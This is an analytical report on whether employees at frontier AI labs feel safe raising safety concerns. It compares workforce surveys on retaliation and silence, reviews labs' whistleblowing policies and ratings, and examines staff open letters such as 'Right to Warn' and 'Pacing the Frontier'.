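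The researchers found that 38% of developers at small startups thought their product was having a net negative effect on society, compared with 11% at large firms. Startups may build riskier things, but the researchers also suggest that employees of big firms could be more cautious about admitting harm. If so, a survey might find fewer problems at a large lab than at a small one because the large lab's staff are more guarded.

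#### Telling senior colleagues

Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) asked more directly about speaking up in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*. They recruited 217 software practitioners in August 2024 and January 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 57% said their employer's software had ethical issues. Among the 122 in this group who said how often they had shared their views on those issues with senior colleagues, 19% answered rarely or never. Among the 116 who answered a further question, 27% said their views had rarely or never influenced the product.

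About a third of the respondents lived in Africa. Women were significantly more likely than men to have told senior colleagues what they thought, and answers also differed by race and country. Men from rich countries probably make up a larger share of staff at an American frontier lab than of the survey's respondents, so the 19% may understate how often people like the lab's staff keep quiet.

Olson and colleagues found that 82% were comfortable sharing information about ethical issues, the same percentage as Movchan's "AI workers" who had stayed quiet in a meeting. Anyone comparing only the headline numbers could misread Olson's result. The printed question does not say with whom the information would be shared, and the researchers interpret the answer as comfort with telling the anonymous survey, so it reveals little about telling a boss.

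Neither of these studies collected answers in 2026, and no survey of speaking up among tech workers in general seems to have done so.

#### The size of the complaint

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, give no baseline percentage and warn readers not to look for one. Between May and August 2022 they received 115 survey replies from software engineers, 21 of whom they also interviewed. The survey asked whether people had ever had ethical concerns about a software system they were asked to contribute to. People with such concerns had the most reason to answer the survey, which was advertised on Twitter, programming message boards and channels devoted to software ethics.

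The study is more useful for what it found about the concerns themselves, which ranged from a single bug to the existence of a whole industry. An engineer who noticed a possible error in safety simulations for construction cranes got an enthusiastic response and a big investigation. Another, who worked for a payday lender, objected to payday lending itself. He said this was "not really a concern you can raise", because it amounted to asking the founders to shut down the business.

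Employees at frontier labs presumably have both kinds of concern. Dana, the engineer whose lab published her test result under the wrong model version, wants a correction that would do the company little harm. A colleague might think the lab should stop building more powerful models. If a survey asked them whether the lab welcomes safety concerns, they could truthfully give opposite answers even if they had the same manager. A baseline drawn from questions about fraud or harassment would be a better comparison for Dana's complaint than for her colleague's, since companies usually at least claim to want reports of fraud.

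Some of the engineers described retaliation or threats of it. One objected to a feature that would have wrongly denied some people insurance, and his manager threatened to fire him if he did not build it. A director told another engineer, who worked on software for the aid sector, that the sector was small and that their career in it was more or less over. The field of frontier labs is even smaller. Several respondents described a milder obstacle, which was not wanting to spoil a friendly relationship with their boss. One found it easier to object when working remotely because he cared less what his manager thought of him.

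The job market has probably changed since then. One of Widder's interviewees recalled that even after the 2008 crash, every developer he knew who lost a job found another within a week or two. In early 2026, the founder of a tax software company told Holloway-Brown that developers wondered whether they could find another job at all. These are only two people's impressions, but they give reason to be wary of using results from 2019 or 2022 as a baseline for fear in 2026.

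### Misconduct and retaliation in the wider workforce

The Global Business Ethics Survey measures whether employees saw misconduct, whether they reported it, and whether they then experienced retaliation. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), an American membership organisation, has run it in various forms since 1994. The newest edition appears to be the American one in *ECI Announces Publication of the Global Business Ethics Survey U.S. Trends Report* (2025), which Deloitte sponsored. More than 2,800 employees responded, and the main results date from 2023.

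Of these employees, 46% had observed misconduct, and 64% of those observers reported it. The rate of perceived retaliation was 49%. This rate covers only employees who made a report, because the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2021) describes it as the retaliation employees perceive after reporting misconduct.

In a company of 1,000 people with these rates, 460 would see misconduct. Of those, 294 would report it and 166 would not. About 144 of the people who reported it would believe they had suffered for doing so.

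A retaliation rate of this kind cannot serve as a baseline for fear, because any employee can fear retaliation, including the 540 who saw nothing wrong. One well-publicised dismissal could frighten hundreds of employees but would add only one case to the retaliation count. If everyone at a company were too afraid to report anything, there would be no retaliation rate to calculate.

Subtracting one figure from the other would also be a mistake. If 33% of workers say fear would stop them reporting and 49% of those who report say they suffered for it, workers have not necessarily underestimated the danger, because the share deterred by fear is not an estimate of the risk. An employee who thinks the risk is 20% may keep quiet because she has a mortgage, while another who puts it at 60% may report anyway.

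Retaliation and reporting are only loosely connected in the American figures. Perceived retaliation fell between 2020 and 2023, which should have encouraged people to come forward, but the share of witnesses who reported misconduct also fell, from 71% to 64%. Employees may have been slow to learn that conditions were safer. Or people with the riskiest complaints may have stopped making them, in which case the retaliation rate fell because employees were more cautious.

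#### Willingness and silence

Surveys of employees in general also suggest that people report misconduct less often than they say they would. The accounting firm EY cites a 2024 report by Ethisphere, a company that assesses corporate ethics programmes, in which 93% of employees said they would report misconduct if they saw it, but 50% of those who had observed it directly had done so. So if 90% of a lab's staff said they would raise a serious concern, that would be an ordinary result and offer little reassurance.

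A year later the proportion was about the same. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025) says that half of employees who witness misconduct do not report it, based on more than 1.2 million employee responses from 98 companies. The sample is large, but companies that let Ethisphere survey their staff probably take ethics more seriously than those that don't. ECI's figure for non-reporting was lower, at 36%, and it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the countries, the companies or the questions.

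Two estimates of the share of all staff who stayed silent agree more closely. In EY's *Global Integrity Report*, 19% of employees had chosen not to report a concern about misconduct in the past two years, and ECI's results imply 17%. EY's figure for board members was 43%. Board members may see more to worry about; in Doteveryone's survey, senior managers and executives were more than twice as likely as junior staff to have experienced a harmful decision. A lab survey with many managers might therefore find more silence than one of junior engineers, even if the managers had less to fear.

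Outside the labs, employees may stay silent more often because they think speaking up is futile than because they fear retaliation. In a survey reported by CPA Practice Advisor, 56% of employees who had not reported an incident thought that doing so would make no difference, while 36% feared retaliation. Movchan's survey could not have produced a similar result because fear was already part of the question.

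#### How far the baseline moves

The American retaliation rate has changed so much that the choice of baseline year matters almost as much as the choice of question. According to the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018), the rate was 22% in 2013 and 44% in the survey published in 2018. The 2023 rate of 49% was a fall from 2020, so the 2020 rate must have been higher still. If 35% of those who reported a concern at a lab suffered retaliation, the lab's rate would be worse than the 2013 figure but better than any of the later ones.

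ECI has published two different reporting rates for what appears to be the same round of its survey. In 2018 it announced that 69% of American employees who saw misconduct had reported it, but its 2025 release gives 75% for 2017. The difference may be because the newer figure covers only for-profit companies. By 2023, reporting had fallen by 5 points if the 69% figure is the right baseline, or by 11 points if the 75% figure is.

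Differences between countries are larger still. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Global Workplace Survey* cites international ECI data in which retaliation rates range from 29% in China to 74% in India. Some of the gap may come from differences in what people call retaliation or will admit in a questionnaire, since it would be surprising if workers in India suffered so much more of it for the same conduct. Whatever the explanation, an American baseline would be a poor match for Google DeepMind's many staff in London.

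### Employees who use AI

Writer, which sells AI agents to businesses, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 2,400 people between 17 December 2025 and 25 January 2026. They asked specifically about fear of reporting AI problems. Half of the respondents were senior executives, and the other half were employees who used generative AI at work.

HRreview's *Employees 'stay silent' over harmful AI errors at work* reports that 28% of employees had seen AI tools produce output that was dangerously wrong, unethical or biased. Three in ten felt unsafe raising such problems inside their company because they feared retaliation.

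The survey does not show that 30% of people who see harmful output are afraid to report it. If both percentages refer to all 1,200 employees, about 336 had seen harmful output and 360 felt unsafe reporting it. At least 24 of those who felt unsafe had therefore seen no harmful output, and the number who had seen it and felt unsafe reporting it could be anywhere from 0 to 336.

The respondents used AI as an office tool and did not build it. Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) calls the employees "non-technical", and the breakdown in Writer's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026) lists HR, finance, legal, marketing, sales and "CS", presumably customer service or similar. Half of the employees were managers. Most could not tell an outsider anything about how a model was trained.

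They also have a different reason to be afraid. In the same survey, 60% of executives planned to lay off employees who could not or would not use AI, so someone in marketing who complains about a chatbot's answers might look like a reluctant user. A safety tester at a frontier lab who finds a dangerous answer is doing her job, and is more likely to get into trouble when the finding threatens a launch date.

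Writer has a commercial interest in the results. It sells AI and advertises tools that keep AI under the supervision of a customer's IT department, so the 28% and the survey's many reports of dangerous output and poor oversight could help it sell them. Its descriptions of the survey are also careless. The press release lists Ireland and the Benelux countries, but the report's download page lists Australia instead. The share of chief executives who fear for their jobs is 64% in one and 61% in the other. HRreview describes the entire sample as British.

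According to HRreview, 90% of executives believed employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 30% figure for employees, since an executive at a company where seven in ten employees feel safe could reasonably say that employees are comfortable. There is also no indication that the executives and employees worked for the same companies.

### Comparing the closest questions

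The table sets Movchan's figure for AI workers beside the nearest questions from other surveys.

| What respondents said | Survey | Share of whom | Where and when | Sampling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of negative consequences would stop them reporting issues | Outten & Golden | All employed adults | US, 2025 | Weighted sample from a research firm | 33% |
| Not comfortable voicing concerns without fear of retaliation | Outten & Golden | All employed adults | US, 2025 | Weighted sample from a research firm | 10% |
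| Do not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour, for fear of retaliation | Writer | Non-technical employees who use AI | Several countries, 2025–26 | Not given | 30% |
| Stayed quiet in a meeting because speaking up felt risky | Movchan Agency | "AI workers" | Country not given, published 2026 | Not given | 82% |
| Chose not to report a concern about misconduct in the past two years | EY | All employees | Many countries, 2024 report | Not given | 19% |
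| Saw misconduct and did not report it | Ethics & Compliance Initiative | Employees who saw misconduct | US, 2023 | Not given | 36% (17% of all staff) |
| Rarely or never told senior colleagues their views on ethical issues | Olson and colleagues | Practitioners who saw such issues in their employer's software | Many countries, 2024–25 | Paid volunteers | 19% |
| Did nothing about a potentially harmful decision | Miller and Coldicutt | Tech workers who experienced one | UK, 2019 | Online sample selected by job | 10% |
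| Perceived retaliation after reporting | Ethics & Compliance Initiative | Employees who reported misconduct | US, 2023 | Not given | 49% (14% of all staff) |

The most comparable figures are Writer's 30% and Outten & Golden's 33%. Both questions are about fear that deters people from reporting, both figures are shares of all respondents, and the fieldwork was no more than three months apart. Office staff therefore seem about as afraid to report a faulty AI tool as American workers are to report other problems. The comparison is still rough, because the countries differ and nobody outside Writer knows how it found its respondents.

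Tech workers may be no more willing to report concerns than other employees, although the table shows that only 10% did nothing in Doteveryone's survey while 36% of ECI's witnesses did not report. Most of that gap could come from the wording, because Doteveryone counted complaining to a colleague as taking action. Respondents could choose several actions, and 47% told a manager or HR while 29% went to an external body, so between 47% and 76% did at least one of these. ECI's reporting rate of 64% falls within that range.

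Movchan's 82% is hardly comparable to the 17% and 19% for silence among all staff, though it is more than four times as high. ECI and EY asked about misconduct, while Movchan asked about any doubt about accuracy that someone had ever kept to themselves in a meeting. A fair comparison would require asking a few hundred ordinary office workers Movchan's exact question. If 75% of them also said yes, the figure for AI workers would be only 7 points higher.

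Even reports on a single survey can confuse its denominators. HCAMag's *HR warned of 'systemic failure' as fear of retaliation remains rampant* reported Outten & Golden's finding that 22% of workers knew of illegal or unethical conduct, then wrote that 33% "of them" remain silent out of fear, which would be about 7% of all workers. The 33% was a share of all respondents, most of whom knew of no misconduct, and those respondents were describing what they would do, not what they had done.

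On another page, the law firm Outten & Golden quotes a much higher figure for a much smaller group. Ethisphere found that 59% of employees who would not report misconduct cite fear of retaliation. If only about 7% of employees would not report it, as Ethisphere's figures from the previous year suggest, those citing fear are roughly 4% of the workforce. A lab's result of 20% could look low against the 59% or high against the 4%, because the two percentages have different bases.

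Hardly any survey results for frontier lab staff can yet be compared with those for other workers. AIWI's first survey found that most respondents did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, and Outten & Golden found that 44% of American workers were unaware of government whistleblower programmes. But a company policy and a federal programme are too different for a comparison of these figures to mean much. Doteveryone's comparison between AI workers and other tech workers is valid, though only for Britain in 2019 and only for how often people saw harmful decisions and what they did about them.

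A future survey of lab staff could avoid most of these problems by copying a question and its answer options word for word from a survey of the general workforce. It would also have to adjust for age. In Outten & Golden's survey, 41% of workers under 35 said that fear would stop them reporting issues, compared with 35% of those aged 35 to 44, 33% of those aged 45 to 54 and 8% of those aged 65 or over. If 60% of a lab's staff were under 35, 30% were 35 to 44 and the rest were 45 to 54, the right baseline for that lab would be about 38%, not 33%.

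If the lab surveyed 400 randomly chosen employees and 40% said fear would stop them, its staff would appear about as fearful as other Americans their age. The combined sampling error of the two surveys is about 6 points, so the lab's figure would have to be at least about 45% to show that its employees were unusually afraid.

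## Trust in leadership and what companies say about their own reporting systems

An employee who isn't afraid of her managers may still keep a concern to herself if she thinks they won't believe her or won't act. Suppose Dana, the engineer whose lab published her test result under the wrong model version, thinks there is an 80% chance that senior managers would believe her and, if they did, a 50% chance that they would correct the report. She would then give her complaint a 40% chance of working. If they had already broken a few promises to her, she might lower those figures to 50% and 20%, which would leave a 10% chance. She could sensibly complain in the first case and keep quiet in the second, even if the risk to her promotion were the same.

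Low trust in leadership probably makes reporting a safety concern seem riskier as well as less useful. A ban on retaliation is a promise from the company's leaders, and an employee who doubts their word about safety has little reason to rely on that promise when her job is at stake.

Trust also affects whether a concern stays inside the company. The SEC pays awards for tips that lead to large penalties. According to its 2021 annual report, which AIWI cites, three quarters of recipients had first tried to raise the problem with their employer. All of them eventually went to the SEC, so the figure leaves out employees whose company fixed the problem when they first complained.

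Too much trust can also discourage reports. If Dana admires her leaders, she may assume they already know about the wrong version and have a good reason for it. High confidence in leadership is therefore not evidence that staff speak up, so a survey should ask about both.

### What the labs told the Future of Life Institute

Several labs have described their reporting systems in questionnaires from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology and grades AI companies on safety. It published the latest answers in July in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The table shows which companies answered the whistleblowing questions in each round.

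| Round | Answered | Returned the questionnaire but skipped these questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | OpenAI, xAI | Zhipu AI (later renamed Z.ai) |
| Late 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Z.ai |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta | Google DeepMind, Z.ai |

In 2026, Google DeepMind and Z.ai both skipped the questions by reporting no changes since the previous year. Google DeepMind had answered in full the year before, but Z.ai had declined to answer, so its 2026 reply contains no information about its reporting system. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not return the 2026 questionnaire, and the index does not cover Microsoft.

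Most of the questions were multiple choice. The companies knew that the institute planned to publish their answers and that its expert panel would consider them in grading, so each had a reason to choose the most flattering option it could defend.

In the late 2025 round published by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the strongest available answer on anonymity. They said they accepted anonymous reports with technical protections, such as an encrypted system, and promised confidentiality to people who gave their names. Google DeepMind reported only the technical protections. xAI allowed anonymous reports but specified no technical protections.

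OpenAI objected to the wording of a question about which forms of retaliation it prohibits. It replied that the law already treats dismissal, demotion, bad reviews and pay cuts as retaliation, so its general ban covers them. In mid-2025 it had also selected exclusion from meetings and blacklisting within the industry, but its later replies mention neither. The general ban may well cover both, but employees worry about subtle reprisals like these, and an explicit list would help someone who had just been excluded from a meeting.

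Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta said that they protect former employees from retaliation. OpenAI did not tick that option in any round, although by 2026 it had added research partners, suppliers and people who help whistleblowers to its list of protected groups. Former employees can still have a lot to lose, as in the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, whose vested equity came under threat only when he left OpenAI.

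The answers about disclosure outside the company are harder to reconcile. One question asked whether the policy protects employees who go to outsiders, including regulators and accredited journalists, when internal channels fail. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both claimed full protection, but both also said that their agreements contain clauses limiting public disclosure, and OpenAI's note on the first question mentioned only government agencies. These answers leave it unclear whether an employee who called a journalist would be fully protected. Anthropic said in late 2025 that its agreements contain no clauses that could deter staff from disclosing safety concerns.

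The questionnaire listed five kinds of concern that a policy might explicitly cover. One was misleading communications about AI capabilities and discrepancies between public claims and internal practice. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta ticked all five. OpenAI ticked the other four in every round but never that one. If Dana worked at OpenAI, she could probably report the wrong version as a safety concern, but she would have to argue herself that it counted as one.

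#### xAI's changing answers

In the mid-2025 round, also published by the Future of Life Institute, xAI said it had no anonymous reporting and that investigators needed management's approval to look into a report. A few months later, it said staff could report anonymously and that investigators could act independently, even against senior managers.

Other answers moved in the opposite direction. xAI listed four kinds of reportable concern in the first round but only breaches of the law in the second. It also named five prohibited forms of retaliation in the first round, then chose "none of the above" in the second.

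xAI may have rewritten its policy, or a different person may have filled in the form with a stricter idea of what "explicitly" means. Its policy is private, so outsiders can't tell. The same doubt applies to any answer about a private policy, including the reassuring ones.

#### Policy and experience

None of the 16 whistleblowing questions covers how many reports a company received, what happened to the people who made them, or whether staff trust the system. A lab could truthfully give the best answer to all 16 even if a manager had ignored an employee's complaint and the employee's promotion had stalled.

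A company's description of its reporting system can be useful to an employee who raises a concern. If the company promises to acknowledge reports within seven days and she has heard nothing by the eighth, she knows it has broken the promise. OpenAI had no such deadline in 2025, but by 2026 it promised to acknowledge reports within seven days and give updates within 30. The 30-day limit roughly matches the monthly updates that California's SB 53 has required since January 2026.

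### Which policies outsiders can read

AIWI rates companies on three levels according to how much they disclose about their reporting systems. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than a contact address and the fact that a policy exists. At Level 1, the company publishes the policy itself, including who is protected and how investigations work. Level 2 requires evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, complaints of retaliation and the share of whistleblowers who later left.

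In AIWI's 2025 ratings of six companies, only OpenAI reached Level 1, and the other five had published no whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) recorded in November that Anthropic had no public policy but planned to share more soon. Anthropic has since published one, leaving four of the six companies without a public policy as of June 2026.

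The table also shows the institute's scores for the quality of each company's policy. The institute scored 29 features, such as appeal rights and protection for investigators, from 0 to 10.

| Company | Public whistleblowing policy by June 2026 | Score out of 10 | Main basis for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for breaches of its safety framework | 5.7 | Published policy |
| Google DeepMind | No, but Google's code of conduct is public | 5.6 | The company's answers |
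| OpenAI | Yes | 5.4 | Published policy |
| Meta | No, but its code of conduct is public | 4.7 | Harassment policy and the company's answers |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | The company's answers from late 2025 |
| Mistral | No | 0.5 | A short public statement |

Anthropic's public policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company told the institute that a separate internal policy, which outsiders can't read, covers breaches of the law and of other company rules. The public policy also lets employees inquire informally about a possible breach. This could help people who doubt that they could recognise a serious concern, as about half the respondents to AIWI's first survey did.

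A public policy also lets employees read the rules without anyone at work knowing, which matters if asking feels risky. Meta said it kept its policy private because all its personnel can already read it and the code of conduct summarises it.

Small differences between the scores mean little. The institute gave a zero wherever it had no information, so a zero can mean either that a safeguard doesn't exist or that the institute had no information about it. Google DeepMind scored slightly higher than OpenAI, even though its score rests largely on its own statements and OpenAI's policy is public. AIWI mentions a Dutch evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in which Google finished in the bottom three. Google may have done better in the index because the other AI companies' systems are weak, or because the institute accepted most of its answers.

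Another rating ranks the companies very differently. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies, including how well each framework supports a culture of speaking up. On that measure, Anthropic got 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%. OpenAI has a much fuller reporting policy than xAI, but that policy is separate from the safety framework being scored, and xAI's framework promised protection from retaliation while OpenAI's did not. Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not reflect what a company does.

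The institute called Meta's policy scores reasonable but thought Meta had undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams. Meta is also developing a process for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its safety framework. All reports would eventually reach the Chief AI Officer, among others, even when an employee was complaining about that officer's own decision.

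### Who handles a report at OpenAI

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy was the first of these policies to become public, in October 2024, after a row over the company's restrictive non-disclosure agreements. In December 2025, Transformer objected that OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a complaint led to a dispute.

The conflict exists because a company's lawyers represent the company, not the employee. If Dana reports that the lab published the wrong test result, the lawyers have a good reason to correct it quickly, since a continuing error could make a lawsuit worse. They also have a reason to discourage her from writing down who knew about it and when. Which reason prevails may depend on how likely the lawyers think it is that outsiders will find out.

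OpenAI does not appear to have replied to the objection directly, but it published a revised policy a month later. According to OpenAI (2026), its Compliance, Legal, Employee Relations and Security teams handle reports of possible breaches of the law or company policy, and some issues may also go to the Audit Committee of its board. Employees can report anonymously through a 24-hour Integrity Line, introduced in April 2024. In the announcement, OpenAI does not explain who decides which issues go to the committee. The Security team's role may also worry some employees, since security teams often investigate leaks.

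The company's questionnaire answers are a better response to the objection. OpenAI said that staff can take a report to a board member or an independent third party, and that its investigators can examine senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. An employee who distrusts the lawyers could therefore report to someone else first, though she may not be able to keep the lawyers out of the case later.

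The institute gave OpenAI, Meta and xAI 3 out of 10 each on whether they have a provably independent person or department to receive reports. Anthropic got 5 and Google DeepMind 8. Of the five, only Anthropic scored any points for a system that lets investigators and an anonymous reporter exchange messages securely. Without such a system, an investigator who needed to know which of Dana's files was the right one could not ask her.

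### Surveys by the companies themselves

AIWI lists anonymous surveys of whether employees know about and trust their company's reporting system as an example of Level 2 evidence. None of the six companies it assessed in 2025 met that level. The Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies in its 2026 index a zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work. Elsewhere, publishing whistleblowing statistics is not unusual; 54% of 70 Dutch companies did so in a 2024 study cited by AIWI.

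The institute's idea of good practice includes at least one anonymised survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear". For OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the institute cites dismissals, lawsuits and leaks as evidence of the reporting culture, rather than survey results.

The 70% target is not very demanding. In Writer's survey, about seven in ten office employees already felt safe reporting harmful AI output, and they were not responsible for testing frontier models. A company-wide figure can also hide low agreement among safety staff, whose answers matter most. Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, of whom 50 work on safety. If 722 of the other 950 agree with the statement but only ten of the safety staff do, the lab scores 73% and meets the target even though 40 of its 50 safety staff did not agree.

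Large technology companies often survey their own staff, and the results sometimes leak. Even genuine figures can mislead. As in Outten & Golden's survey, the result can depend on how a reader counts the neutral answers. Employees who report "confidence" in their leaders might mean confidence that they can beat a competitor, and could still think them reckless. Whoever leaked a slide of results probably chose it for a reason, and other slides might have given a different impression.

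xAI has mentioned a staff survey in public, but on another subject. In its risk management framework of August 2025, xAI (2025) listed a survey of employees' "views and projections of important future developments in AI", such as gains in capability and benchmark results. It appears among the things that the company "may publish". Stelling and colleagues counted this in xAI's favour when they scored its risk culture, and forecasts from people who build the models could be valuable. But an engineer can predict next year's benchmark scores accurately and still be terrified of her manager.

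In the same framework, xAI promises that employees can anonymously report failures to follow it, with protection from retaliation. Its newer framework (xAI, 2026) lists escalation by employees among the ways the company may learn of a critical incident. xAI would need a different survey to find out whether employees would use either route.

### Why executives may misjudge how safe staff feel

Answers to questions about trust depend heavily on the respondent's rank. The communications firm Edelman (2026) reported in October that 79% of executives worldwide (executive directors up to chief executives) said management always tells employees the truth, compared with 46% of "associates", who manage nobody.

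"Always" is a high standard, so many of the other 54% of associates may think that management is usually honest. Edelman sells communication advice, so it has an interest in the result, and its summary gives no sample size. Still, the 33-point gap is large, and both groups answered the same question.

A result that combines ranks therefore depends on how many people of each rank answered. If half the respondents were executives and half were associates, 62.5% would say that management always tells the truth, but with one executive for every 19 associates, about 48% would.

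Part of the gap probably exists because executives are rating themselves. They may also know more about what the company is doing. Edelman found that 78% of executives but only 55% of associates said management communicates regularly about the organisation. For example, a junior engineer who hears only that the schedule has changed might suspect a worse reason than the one known to an executive who was in the meeting where the company decided to delay a safety test.

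The associates could be wrong about how honest their leaders are, but that hardly matters for predicting whether they will report a problem, because they will act on what they believe.

Leaders also get a misleading sample of their staff's concerns. Suppose ten people in a company have a serious concern, and only the four who feel safe take it to the chief executive. She doesn't hear from the other six, so she could honestly conclude that people find her approachable. This may be one reason 90% of the executives in Writer's survey thought employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI.

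Executives can't tell from the number of reports alone how much danger staff see or how afraid they are to report it. Eight reports could come from a lab where ten people see a danger and eight report it, or from one where 80 people see a danger and only eight report it. The second lab has both more danger and more fear. A fall in reports could likewise mean less danger or more fear, and an executive who feels sure that staff trust her is likely to assume it means less danger.

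More reports may even be a good sign. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American public companies. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits. This is an association, and well-run companies may be better at both attracting reports and avoiding fines, but it suggests that a low number of reports should not be taken as reassuring.

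A lab could measure, at little cost, how far its leaders misjudge employees' fear of speaking up. Before an anonymous staff survey, it could ask each executive to predict the share of employees who would feel able to raise a safety concern without fear. If the average prediction were 85% and the result were 60%, the executives would have overestimated by 25 points. Comparing predictions with results for each team large enough to protect anonymity would show executives where they were most mistaken.

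## What staff do: open letters, leaks and public whistleblowing

Executives can survey their staff, but outsiders mostly have to rely on what lab employees do, such as signing open letters, resigning in public or talking to journalists. Employees can lose jobs or friendships over these acts, so the acts are better evidence of willingness to raise concerns than survey answers are. But outsiders see only the people who acted and have to guess why the others didn't.

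### Two open letters

Thirteen people signed the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about risks. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reported that they also accused AI companies of retaliating against people who spoke out, and that six signatories stayed anonymous.

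AIWI lists the signers who gave their names. There were seven, counting Daniel Kokotajlo. All five from OpenAI had already left the company, so any current OpenAI employees who signed must have done so anonymously.

The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July 2026. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the letter (Notebookcheck, *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*). It had 1,134 signers on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). A GitHub user saved a copy of the first day's list and counted 267 anonymous signers (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

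| | "Right to Warn", June 2024 | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | 13 | 1,134 on the first day; 1,324 five days later |
| Anonymous signers | 6 (46%) | 267 of the first 1,134 (24%) |
| OpenAI employees who signed by name while working there | None | Scores, including the chief scientist |
| Subject | Confidentiality agreements and retaliation at AI companies | Tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary |
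| Companies' response | OpenAI defended its safety record | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

The fall in the anonymous share is weak evidence by itself, because only 13 people signed in 2024. If three of the six anonymous signers had given their names, the two shares would have been almost equal. The change at OpenAI is more striking, because in 2024 none of its current staff signed openly, and two years later its chief scientist, chief research officer and head of safety all did.

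#### Who the signers were

Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) called the July letter's signatories "verified", but no description of how the organisers checked signatures appears to be public. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an OpenAI employee known online as roon, who wrote that he had signed with his real name and that the organisers preferred to display the pseudonym. The organisers therefore knew who at least one pseudonymous signer was, and "anonymous" may mean hidden from the public and the employer but not from the organisers.

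Mowshowitz also reproduces Andrew Trask's estimate that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed by the evening of 28 July, or about 4% across the three. Trask took employee numbers from LinkedIn and counted signers by searching the letter's web page for each company's name. Both methods are rough, because LinkedIn counts anyone who lists the company as an employer, and a text search could count a signer twice if the page repeated the employer beside a comment. The signers listed under Google also include people outside DeepMind, such as a security chief at Google Cloud, so the share of DeepMind staff was probably below 1.9%.

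Even if all 1,324 eventual signers had worked at these three companies, they would have made up only 5% of Trask's total. They also chose to sign, so their views do not show what the rest of the staff think.

#### Less fear, safety in numbers or a milder message

The July letter was much less risky to sign than the 2024 letter, whose signers accused their own industry of silencing people. The July signers criticised no company and didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among them, so Anthropic engineers who signed were agreeing with their boss. Mowshowitz thinks the careful wording attracted so many people because those who opposed a slowdown now could still support preparing for one.

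Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In Movchan's poll, however, 72% of "AI workers" supported a pause. The two are hard to reconcile, because people who sign a letter about slowing AI should be at least as worried as their colleagues. Wildeford's remark is one man's impression, and some signers did publicly call for a slowdown, but it is another reason to doubt that the poll describes people at frontier labs.

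The number of signers probably helped too. If a company is willing to dismiss three people over a letter and 11 employees sign, each has a 27% chance of being dismissed. If 330 sign, as at OpenAI on the first day, the chance is below 1%. This protection works only if people expect others to join them. Google and OpenAI staff made a similar argument in a February 2026 letter about military uses of AI, claiming that officials were trying to divide the companies. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

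Fear may also have fallen since 2024, but the letters can't show whether it did, because their message changed along with the number of signers. A fair test would need a letter as critical as the 2024 one and open to the same staff.

Two details from July suggest that signing is a poor measure of fear. Almost a quarter of the first day's signers hid their names, although the most senior people in the industry had signed openly. Some of the anonymous signers may have worked for a company that had not endorsed the letter, and others may have worried about online abuse, a future employer or a visa application. After OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which removed most of the risk for their staff, only 190 more people signed in five days. Most of those who didn't sign were probably busy, indifferent or opposed.

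Self-interest also matters. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, the vast majority of its employees threatened to quit unless he returned. Platformer points out that their equity could be worth millions of dollars under a more commercial company. These employees were willing to defy a board when they expected to gain from it, so a safety letter with few signatures doesn't necessarily mean that staff are too timid to act together.

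### Dissent under one's own name

On 7 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on social media that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing to build the technology before anyone less careful did.

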